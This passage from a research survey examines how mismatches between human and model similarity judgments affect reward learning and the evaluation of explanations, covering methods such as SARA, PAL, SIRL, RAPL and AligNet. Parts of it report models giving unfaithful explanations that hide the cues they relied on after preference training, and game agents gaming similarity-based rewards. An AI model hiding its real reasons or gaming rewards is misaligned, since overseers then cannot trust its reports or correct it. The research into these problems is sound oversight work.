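| Labels reversed | Hopping, SARA | Hopping, Preference Transformer | Kitchen, SARA | Kitchen, Preference Transformer |
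|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| 10% | 83.7 | 86.3 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| 40% | 65.8 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 49.5 |

Averaged over six tasks and four error rates, SARA scored 5.5 points higher than Preference Transformer, 4.9 higher than a version of it that drops suspicious labels, and 14.9 higher than a third method. The paper reports that all three differences are statistically significant, but its test treats the 24 results as independent when they come from only six tasks, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Rajaram and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry models can still do better when the labels are good.

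SARA's rewards also correlated better with the tasks' true rewards than the two reward models' rewards did at every error rate. SARA's correlation was as high as 0.86 on one walking task, but only 0.06 on the kitchen task in the table, even with no labels reversed. So similarity to what people preferred can be a poor measure of the true reward at any given moment.

The method tolerates errors because a trajectory wrongly marked as preferred usually looks unlike the other preferred ones. In one dataset, many such trajectories ended up far from $z_p^*$. But a correctly labelled example could also end up far away if it is unusual. If nearly all the replies that doctors preferred gave a dose, and one rightly told the parent to call an ambulance instead, a method like SARA might treat that label as a mistake. Splitting the pairs also discards the fact that a doctor compared the 0.5 mg reply directly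 with the 5 mg one. The networks could still learn that dose matters if it consistently separated the two sets, but 5 mg may be right for one drug and dangerous for another. Rajaram and colleagues tested only simulated robots, with one standard of good behaviour per task, so these are possible problems for language models rather than observed ones.

### When the encoder's "close" is not the overseer's

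Some text systems use an existing embedding for this kind of reward, without first training it on preferences. *RLNVR* (2025) rewards a new social media post for its similarity to earlier posts that did well. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) rewards a model's output for its cosine similarity $s$ to a reference text. Outputs below a threshold $\tau$ get no reward, and the others get $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. This is meant to treat paraphrases as equally good. But if $\tau$ were 0.8 and the 5 mg reply had a similarity of 0.98 to a 0.5 mg reference, the reply would get 90% of the maximum reward.

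The choice of distance matters when the model can't reproduce the reference exactly and has to trade one error against another. If the model could always produce the reference, the choice would hardly matter, because the reference is at distance zero from itself under any distance. The choice also matters when the encoder places bad outputs very close to the reference. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it searches for whatever earns a high reward, including those bad outputs.

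*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in game-playing agents. The reward was the cosine similarity between an instruction and a recording of what the agent had done. Recordings still got high scores when the researchers reversed them, negated the instruction, or removed or reordered some of the steps. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward with easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of completing the task. Agents trained on these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

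In a direct comparison, Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding wrong behaviour did more damage than failing to reward correct behaviour. An agent can keep looking after it misses a reward, but if it is rewarded for the wrong action, it has a reason to repeat that action. For the medical chatbot, placing the 5 mg reply too close to the reference would therefore be worse than placing a safe paraphrase too far away.

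In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of an encoder grouping images by the wrong feature. They used CLIP to embed images of five robot tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The embeddings clustered by camera position rather than by task, so moving the camera could change the reward more than making progress on the task did. As part of their remedy, they find the direction in the embedding space that leads from the start of a task to its goal, and multiply distances along every other direction by $1-\alpha$. This amounts to choosing an $M$ with weight 1 along the task direction and $(1-\alpha)^2$ elsewhere. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the other directions count for a hundredth as much in squared distance. Together with fine-tuning and a threshold for weak matches, this outperformed earlier rewards of the same kind on simulated tasks. Another robotics method, RAPL,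 uses human feedback to adjust the representation before computing rewards from it.

Evidence on text is thinner. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its trained reward model predicted preferences much better than similarity to a reference answer did, even when similarity was measured with OpenAI's strongest embedding model at the time. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) found that counting shared words worked better for its purpose than comparing embeddings, partly because embeddings treat phrases like "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar. But counting shared words wouldn't help with the dosage replies, which share seven of their eight words.

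### More than one ideal and more than one distance

A single ideal point can't describe a person whose best answer depends on the question. If the right dose is 0.5 mg for a child and 5 mg for an adult, an ideal point halfway between them, at 2.75 mg, is wrong for both. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting the ideal point depend on the prompt. It also represents each person's ideal point as a mixture of several shared ones, so that people can have different preferences.

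Chen and colleagues tested this on a dataset of choices between images, to which they had added two artificial groups with different tastes in colour filters. Their model predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. On real comparisons of text summaries, extra ideals made almost no difference, with accuracy at 59.3% for one ideal, 59.7% for five and 59.5% for ten. The researchers suspect that strict labelling instructions for such datasets had removed most of the differences between labellers.

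A shared $M$ causes a different error. Suppose a proofreader has the same ideal reply as the doctor, at (0, 0), but gives wording and dose equal weight. The proofreader will prefer the well-worded reply with the slightly high dose to the wordy one with the right dose. A learner that applies the doctor's $M$ to everyone must infer that the proofreader's ideal has a higher dose or terser wording, so it mistakes a difference in how two people judge similarity for a difference in what they want. In the colour experiment, a separate $M$ for each person predicted preferences better once there were plenty of answers, while a shared one was slightly better with fewer than 20 pairs per person. Separate matrices were practical there because colours had only three features.

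Xu and Davenport, Canal and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues take the items' features as fixed, so no $M$ can separate replies that have the same embedding. If the two dosage replies are 0.01 apart, $M$ must give that direction a weight of 10,000 to place them 1 apart, which would magnify any noise along it. Chen and colleagues replace $M$ with a small neural network that can bend the space as well as stretch it, but in their main tests the network starts from another model's finished embeddings, so it has the same limit.

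## How does the mismatch affect the comparison of explanations?

An overseer can give feedback on a model's reasons as well as its answers. A doctor might approve of the 0.5 mg reply when the chatbot explains that the patient is a child, but reject the same dose when the chatbot gives a reason the doctor doesn't recognize. The unfamiliar reason may still be the one the model used. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it makes sense to people. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a paper on training models with human explanations, treats plausibility as the match between an explanation and the reasons a person would expect, which makes it a similarity judgment.

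There are at least three ways to compare explanations. A person can compare a model's explanation with the one they would have given. A metric can measure how similar two explanations are. A person or a model can grade a written explanation against a reference.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier. In their theory, people start by expecting the AI to classify the picture as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would give to justify each possible answer, and they shift their belief towards the answer whose map is more similar. The shift follows Bayes' rule:

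$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $e$ is the AI's map and $c$ is a possible answer. $P(c\mid x)$ is the person's belief before seeing the map, and $p(e\mid c,x)$ is the likelihood that they would give this map as their own reason for $c$. As in Shepard's law, the likelihood falls exponentially with dissimilarity:

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\,e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$$

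where $s_c$ is the similarity between the AI's map and the person's own map for $c$, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate.

Suppose a photograph contains both a quill and a toaster, and $\lambda$ is 5. The AI's map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map a person would draw for "quill" and 0.4 to the one they would draw for "toaster", so the likelihoods differ by a factor of $e^{5\times0.4}$, or about 7.4. Someone who thought the two answers equally probable before seeing the AI's map would become 88% sure that the AI answered "quill", and someone who was 73% sure of "toaster" would become 73% sure of "quill".

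The theory also implies that an accurate map can leave people's beliefs almost unchanged. If the AI recognized the quill by the tablecloth under it, its map might have a similarity of 0.25 to the person's quill map and 0.2 to their toaster map. The person's belief in the quill would then rise only from 50% to 56%. If the tablecloth were closer to the toaster, an equally accurate map could push people towards the wrong answer.

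Yang and his co-authors tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. Participants had to guess which of two labels the AI had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions they thought were important for each label, and the averaged drawings served as the human maps.

Without saliency maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the AI had chosen the correct label, although it had done so for only about a third of the photographs. The maps made guesses 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

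The theory's predictions correlated with people's guesses at 0.86, although this test was not registered in advance. Some of the agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the first group's guesses about the same photographs. A version that used only those beliefs had a mean squared error 0.014 higher than the full theory's, so comparing the maps also improved the predictions.

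The evidence on how people judge the likeness is weaker. When the researchers replaced their psychological measure with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences, the error rose by only 0.005, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.02). The psychological measure, the cosine similarity between the two maps, is also computed from pixels. Neither measure includes information about which pixels belong to the quill's tip or its feather, so the test can't show whether people compare maps by such parts.

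People may also use explanations without comparing them with their own. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked participants to predict an AI's decisions on subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as the quality of a wine given five measurements. The explanations scored how much each measurement had influenced the AI. In a first study, 20 students thought aloud as they worked. When the scores also showed which answer each measurement favoured, the students added them up. When the scores showed only importance, some students recalled earlier cases with similar values on the important measurements, and others ignored the explanation. In a larger study with 335 people, a strategy that ignored the importance scores was the best fit for between 22% and 35% of the sessions that included them, depending on the dataset.

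Yang's theory may therefore apply best to overseers who already have reasons of their own, as doctors do. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, technicians who classify sleep stages from recordings said they could move on confidently when the regions the AI had marked matched the ones they considered important. In those cases the AI had also agreed with the technician's answer, so the matching reasons may not have been the main cause of their confidence.

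### Scoring how alike two maps are

A developer with thousands of saliency maps needs an automatic way to compare them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried several metrics while testing whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

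The choice of metric can determine whether a saliency map appears to have changed. Many saliency maps give a pixel a positive score if it counts for the answer and a negative score if it counts against it. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 in one map and −4, 3, −2 and 1 in another. The rank correlation between the maps is 1 if the metric ignores the signs, but −1 if it includes them, because each pixel that counted for the answer now counts against it and vice versa.

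For two common ways of making maps, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The correlation without signs stayed higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after the researchers had randomized many layers. Two metrics designed to compare images also reflected this visual likeness. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM):

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\,m_a m_b+k_1}{m_a^2+m_b^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2\,c_{ab}+k_2}{v_a+v_b+k_2}$$

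Here $a$ and $b$ are the two maps, $m$ is a map's average brightness, $v$ is its variance, $c_{ab}$ is the maps' covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that keep the calculation stable. If two maps have the same average and variance, SSIM nearly equals their ordinary correlation.

Researchers still use these metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation evaluation methods, lists both rank correlation and SSIM. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses SSIM to check whether compressing a model changes its explanations, and describes the metric as consistent with human vision's sensitivity to distortions. But two maps can look alike and indicate opposite reasons, as the bird maps show. Adebayo and colleagues themselves wrote that measuring human visual perception was still an active area of research.

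"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that some saliency maps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. An overseer who would have outlined the bird in a photo might approve of such a map, although it shows nothing about what the network learned.

People's judgments of a saliency map also depend on how the developer displays it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people saliency maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that hide everything below a threshold. Each participant saw only one type of display. In each trial, they looked at nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and selected all that faithfully captured an object in the photograph.

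The researchers compared these choices with intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap that divides the area the map and the object share by the total area they cover together. An increase of 0.1 in overlap went with about 0.85 more accepted versions for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks. People seemed to use the extra detail in heatmaps and contours to discount faintly highlighted areas, which they couldn't do with a mask.

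Participants also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.6 on average) than of maps that covered too little (2.4). Intersection over union does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. If an object covers 100 squares, a map that covers the whole object and 100 squares of background scores 0.5, and so does a map that covers only half the object and no background.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous maps, all made by one method, so display may have less effect on clear maps. They also asked only whether a map matched an object, not whether two maps showed the same reason.

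### Grading written explanations against a reference

Language models usually give explanations in words. Suppose a doctor's reference explanation is "The dose is low because the patient is a child." A metric that counts shared words would score "The dose is low because the patient has weak kidneys" above "Children need smaller amounts of this drug", which gives the right reason but shares no words with the reference.

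Comparing embeddings should help with paraphrases, but it can give high scores to explanations that contain little or are wrong. *LExT* (2025), a paper on evaluating written explanations, reports that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings gave a blank explanation a score of 0.31 and an incomplete one 0.58. *MedMeta* (2026) tested BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, on conclusions drawn from medical studies. False conclusions, which models had drawn from negated source material, scored between 0.840 and 0.845, while conclusions based on the correct material scored between 0.835 and 0.855. In five of six model set-ups, the false conclusions scored at least as high as those based on the correct material. *MedMeta* tested conclusions rather than explanations, but a metric that misses a negation in one would probably miss it in the other.

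Metrics based on shared words can agree with human graders better than embeddings do. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, compared automatic scores with blind human grades for 45 written solutions. Three shared-word metrics had correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 with the grades, while sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.32. One possible reason is that a legal argument has to name the right rules and conditions, often in fixed terms. The graders also used a rubric based on the same reference solution as the metrics, so they had some reason to reward similar wording. A model judge rewarded shared words less than the human graders did.

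Studies of models as judges have had mixed results. According to *XAI-Arena* (2026), studies of tasks such as summarization and educational feedback have found moderate to strong correlations between model and human judgments. For explanations of machine learning models, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that model judges rated having no explanation below having one, but their ratings differed significantly from people's on most measures. Their ratings were closest to people's on how understandable an explanation seemed.

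*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three model judges' ratings of models' explanations of their own answers with human ratings. None of the correlations was statistically significant, although the highest were about 0.5. The reported p-values imply about a dozen data points, too few for a correlation of that size to reach significance, so the result doesn't rule out fairly good agreement. The judges also didn't all agree with one another. On trustworthiness, the ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, while those from Gemma3-27B had almost no correlation with either.

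A single reference is a problem for any of these graders if several explanations are valid. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, gives the example of hate speech, which people with different backgrounds may label and explain differently. A doctor might likewise justify a low dose by the child's age or by the child's weight. If the reference mentions only age, a strict grader will penalize the explanation about weight.

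### Do human-like similarities make a model easier to understand?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find it easier to understand the features of models that agree with them about similarity. A feature here is a pattern that a model detects, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. The researchers took features from six image models and showed people pictures that strongly activated each one, with heatmaps of where it occurred. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture. Others described it in words, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how well the descriptions matched the pictures and one another. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

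The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement between model and people correlated with how well people understood the model's features.

| Agreement with people on | Locating the feature | Description fits the pictures | Descriptions fit one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad similarities (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broad similarities (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarities (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
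| Fine similarities (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Which regions of a picture matter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only the correlations in the first row are statistically significant. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of fine similarities or of attention to the same regions. Understanding was at least as strongly related to how tightly a feature was confined to one part of a picture, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99, as it was to broad similarities. The study therefore can't show that making a model's broad similarities more like people's would make its features easier to understand.

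Still, the last row shows that saliency maps can mislead. A model can attend to the same part of a picture as a person but encode something there that the person can't make sense of. In the dosage example, a map might show that the chatbot focused on "0.5 mg", as the doctor did, even if the chatbot treated the number as a string of characters.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to their understanding. Of the six models, participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised model, rating their confidence 3.68 out of 5 on average. Yet DINOv2's features were the hardest to locate, and people's descriptions of them agreed least.

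### Feedback that favours familiar reasons

If overseers prefer explanations like their own, preference training could reward a familiar explanation over a true one. Suppose the chatbot chose 0.5 mg because the question resembled a leaflet in its training data. It could truthfully mention the leaflet, or it could falsely say that it chose the dose because the patient is a child. The leaflet explanation has a similarity of 0.2 to the doctor's own reasoning, and the child explanation has 0.9. If the doctor's score for an explanation is 4 times this similarity, the false explanation scores 2.8 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 94% chance of being preferred. If the doctor could also see which explanation was true, and truth added 3 points, the leaflet explanation would score 0.2 points higher and be preferred about 55% of the time.

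The assumption that overseers reward explanations resembling their own reasoning is plausible but largely untested. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that people may be more likely to accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. In a survey reported in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), 86.6% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer an AI that reasons like a person over equally accurate alternatives. But over half rated truthful explanations of the AI's decision process as essential or very desirable. Yang's experiment shows that people's own explanations influence how they interpret an AI's, but it didn't measure which explanations they would reward. None of these studies independently varied an explanation's truth and its resemblance to the overseer's reasoning and then collected preference labels.

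There is better evidence that a reward model can't distinguish true explanations from false ones. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that it receives only the text of a reply, not the process that produced it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two tasks, each with a cue that could sway its answer, and told it not to use the cue. In one, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told to avoid stereotypes. In the other, it solved a mathematics problem with the solution included in the prompt.

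The researchers then removed the cue and asked again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer suggested by the cue only when the cue was present, and the explanation didn't mention the cue. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations before and after DPO with labels from two reward models.

| Training | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 24.8 |
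| DPO, smaller reward model | 13.2 | 25.7 |
| DPO, larger reward model | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| DPO, smaller reward model told about the cue | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| DPO, larger reward model told about the cue | 12.3 | 23.6 |

The increase was clearest on the pronoun task with the larger reward model, and the smaller one produced no increase on that task. When the researchers sampled 16 replies per mathematics problem instead of taking the model's most likely reply, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27% to 34% with both reward models.

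For the last two rows, the researchers used the same test during training. If the model stopped giving the answer the cue suggested when the cue was removed, they added a sentence to the reply admitting that the model had used the cue. The reward model could then penalize the reply. This reduced unfaithful explanations, but the developer has to know in advance which cue to remove.

Ferreira and colleagues' results show that training on labels from a reward model can lead a model to hide its real reasons. They don't show that it learns to imitate the overseer's reasons, because the reward models penalized admitting to the use of a forbidden cue, not reasoning in an unfamiliar way. The link to similarity judgments is therefore an inference. If a model groups cases differently from its overseer, its true reasons will more often seem strange to the overseer, and feedback that favours familiar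 reasons will more often reward a false explanation.

More plausible explanations aren't necessarily less faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to be more faithful. Larger models did better on both measures, though the sample was small. The comparison doesn't show how training a single model to give more plausible explanations would affect their faithfulness.

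In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers trained image models so that their saliency maps matched the regions people considered important. The match improved for the type of map used in training and for closely related types, but less consistently for explanation methods that hide parts of the picture or fit a simpler model to the AI's behaviour. This could mean that training changed the maps more than it changed what the models relied on, although the other methods may also be less precise.

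A developer could instead reward explanations that help people predict what the model will do. If the chatbot's explanation for a low dose is that the patient is a child, an overseer should expect a higher dose for a 40-year-old, and can change the age to check. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used this kind of test on two Qwen models trained to explain their behaviour, with five other models in place of human readers. The trained explanations helped the weaker readers predict the models' behaviour but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

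Human readers can also fail to predict a model's behavior when its explanation is accurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people explanations of a simulated AI that were 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% correct, in a task where prior knowledge couldn't help. Fewer people predicted the AI well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct ones, only some did much better than chance. A developer who rewards explanations by how well overseers predict the model would therefore sometimes penalize accurate ones.

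## Can a model be taught its overseer's similarity judgments, and does that help?

A developer can try to reduce a mismatch, rather than work around it, by training the model on people's similarity judgments. Researchers have tried this with robots and image models.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and set out the reason for trying. A robot that represents a task differently from its overseer can learn the wrong reward from correct feedback. A good representation, in their account, contains everything that matters to the task and nothing else, takes people little effort to teach, and makes sense to them. They measure how well a robot's representation matches a person's by

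$$\psi=-\min_F\sum_{s}\big\|F^{\top}\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\big\|^2-\lambda\,\dim(\phi_R)$$

where $\phi_R(s)$ and $\phi_H(s)$ are the robot's and the person's representations of the same situation, and $F$ is any linear transformation. The first term is small if a simple calculation can recover the person's representation from the robot's. The second penalizes every extra dimension, to discourage the robot from storing irrelevant details.

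As with linear regression, a chatbot's embedding could do well on the first term and still place the two dosage replies at nearly the same point. The methods below train the distances directly.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three robot trajectories and ask which two are most similar. In their example, a robot carries coffee past a laptop. The owner may want it to keep a full mug away from the laptop but not mind if a small espresso passes close by. Both preferences depend on the distance to the laptop, so an embedding that captures this distance can serve both. The researchers hoped that similarity questions would reveal such features without tying the embedding to one preference.

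Training uses a triplet loss. If $A$ and $P$ are the two similar items and $N$ is the one left out, the loss is

$$\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ is a margin. SIRL adds the same expression with $A$ and $P$ swapped, since the person named a pair rather than a starting point.

Suppose a doctor picks the 0.5 mg reply and its paraphrase as the most similar pair, leaving out the 5 mg reply. In the model, the squared distance from the 0.5 mg reply is 4 to the paraphrase and 1 to the 5 mg reply. With a margin of 1, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Training pulls the paraphrase closer and pushes the 5 mg reply away. Once the two distances have swapped, the same calculation gives 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. Negative values count as zero loss, so this part of the triplet has no further effect.

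In a second stage, SIRL freezes the embedding and trains a small reward network on top of it, using preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model.

The first tests used simulated people. In the harder of two settings, a robot arm moved over a table, and each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The four features that mattered were the arm's height above the table, whether it held things upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's embedding predicted these features better than embeddings trained on 1,000 preference labels or on no human data. Reward networks built on SIRL's embedding also learned 20 new sets of preferences more accurately. With only 100 answers, SIRL did no better than an embedding with random weights.

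That random embedding often beat the ones trained on preference labels. Bobu and colleagues suggest this is because preference labels can teach an embedding features that just happen to correlate with one person's preferences. But their simulated people computed similarity and preference from the same four features, so the similarity answers were bound to be useful. Real people's preferences may depend on a different distance measure than their similarity judgments do, as the colour experiment suggested.

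The user study had ten participants, most with technical backgrounds, and only two features: height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions. The researchers then assigned each person a scenario, such as keeping the robot's arm high to avoid smoke in the kitchen, and collected 100 preference labels. A single embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted the two features with about half the error of a random embedding. Reward networks trained on 70 of a person's labels also predicted the other 30 better with this embedding than with the random one (p = 0.025). The advantage was nearly the same for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of the embedding's training (p = 0.043), so one group's answers may be useful for training on another's preferences.

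The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged the same trajectories differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled to trade off the two features. If a trajectory matches one neighbour in height and the other in distance from the laptop, neither answer is clearly right. The researchers had also told participants which two features to consider, which they acknowledge almost "engineered" the participants' representations.

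The study also leaves open whether people's time is better spent answering similarity questions or preference questions. SIRL used 1,000 similarity answers, while the random embedding used none and got no extra preference labels to compensate.

### Deriving similarity from preferences

Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) doesn't ask about similarity at all. In the first version, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, have a person rank three videos of a robot by preference. They then treat the ranking as a similarity judgment in which the second-best video is closer to the best than the worst one is. The probability of such a judgment is

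$$P=\frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{second})}+e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}$$

If the two distances are 1 and 3, this gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts an image encoder, the network that turns pictures into embeddings, to make the rankings as probable as possible.

RAPL treats the best video in each triplet as the ideal point. This makes the rankings easy to use, but they don't always reflect what a person would call similar. A doctor might rank the 0.5 mg reply first, advice to call an ambulance second and the 5 mg reply last. RAPL would place the ambulance reply closer to the 0.5 mg reply than the 5 mg reply is, although the doctor might think the ambulance and 0.5 mg replies have nothing in common except being safe.

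Optimal transport measures the distance between two videos by how much movement it takes to turn the frames of one into the frames of the other, where each frame is a point in the embedding. The frames of the first video are like equal piles of earth, and those of the second are like equal holes. The distance is the smallest total needed to fill the holes, where each amount of earth is multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose the first video has frames at 0 and 4 on a line and the second has frames at 1 and 5, with half the earth in each pile. Moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, while moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4. The distance is therefore 1.

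The same calculation supplies the reward. RAPL compares the robot's video with one of behaviour the person liked, and the reward for frame $t$ is

$$r_t=-\sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'}\;c_{t,t'}$$

where $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount of earth that the cheapest plan moves from frame $t$ to frame $t'$ of the example, and $c_{t,t'}$ is the cost of moving one unit between them. The robot earns most when its frames closely match the example's. The order of the frames doesn't enter the formula, so a video of single images played backwards would match the original perfectly.

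In one simulated test, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. A simulated person ranked 150 triplets. Robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. None of the other methods got much above 10%. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings tended to rely on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the robot's arm and the background.

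RAPL had an advantage over the ordinary reward model because it also used ten videos of expert performances to compute its rewards. The videos can't explain the whole result, since several of the methods that failed also used optimal transport to match expert videos, but with encoders not tuned on the person's rankings. Even RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the true reward over the course of a video, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary reward model.

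*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RAPL on a real robot arm with real feedback. The robot could already do three tasks, but often in ways the user disliked: it touched the inside of a cup, held a fork by its tines, or squeezed a bag of crisps in the middle. The user supplied 20 rankings for each task. RAPL learned a reward from these, used it to generate 200 more rankings, and trained the robot on those with DPO. The table gives the share of 15 test set-ups in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

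| Task | Before training | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The paper's fivefold saving compares RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 in the last column. Both score 0.67 on average over the three tasks, though RAPL scored lower on the fork task. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two of the 15 set-ups, so the table can't show which of the two is better on any one task. It is fairly good evidence that RAPL does better with 20 rankings than an ordinary reward model does. The saving is useful in practice because collecting 200 rankings for one task took the researchers about a day.

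### Letting a teacher model answer for people

SIRL and RAPL each taught a model about one kind of task. AligNet is an attempt to change how image models represent objects in general. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that powerful image models trained directly on the human odd-one-out choices for the THINGS photographs quickly overfit and forget much of what they could do, because the choices cover only 1,854 images. When the researchers tried this training, the models nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet's categories from one example each. Even on THINGS, they agreed with people less than AligNet's models did.

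AligNet therefore works in three steps. The first is to freeze a large image model, SigLIP, and fit a linear transformation of its embeddings to the human choices. The transformation is fitted to probabilities that a statistical model estimates from those choices, so it also reflects which triplets people are unsure about. A penalty keeps the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, which would leave each image's nearest neighbours unchanged. This step raised SigLIP's odd-one-out accuracy from 44% to 62%.

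The adjusted model then serves as a teacher, labeling the odd one out in 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs. Each set has two images from one cluster of the model's embedding and a third from another.

Finally, the researchers train other models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_s\,\|\,q_s\big)+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$$

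For each triplet $s$ in a batch of $B$, $p_s$ is the teacher's probability for each of the three possible closest pairs, and $q_s$ is the student's. The second term penalizes moving the student's weights $\theta$ away from their starting values $\theta^*$. Given images of a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image models pick the cat because of the background and texture. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and cat a 70% chance of being the closest pair, the fox and starfish 20%, and the cat and starfish 10%. A student that instead gives the fox and cat 20% and the fox and starfish 70% has a loss of 0.63 on this triplet, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities has a loss of zero.

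The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices they collected from 473 people. Some questions compare three different kinds of thing, and others compare three images from one category. They also trained a second group of students with a teacher that had never learned from human judgments. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy in percent for four kinds of image model.

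| Model | Broad: before | Broad: teacher without human data | Broad: AligNet | Fine: before | Fine: teacher without human data | Fine: AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |

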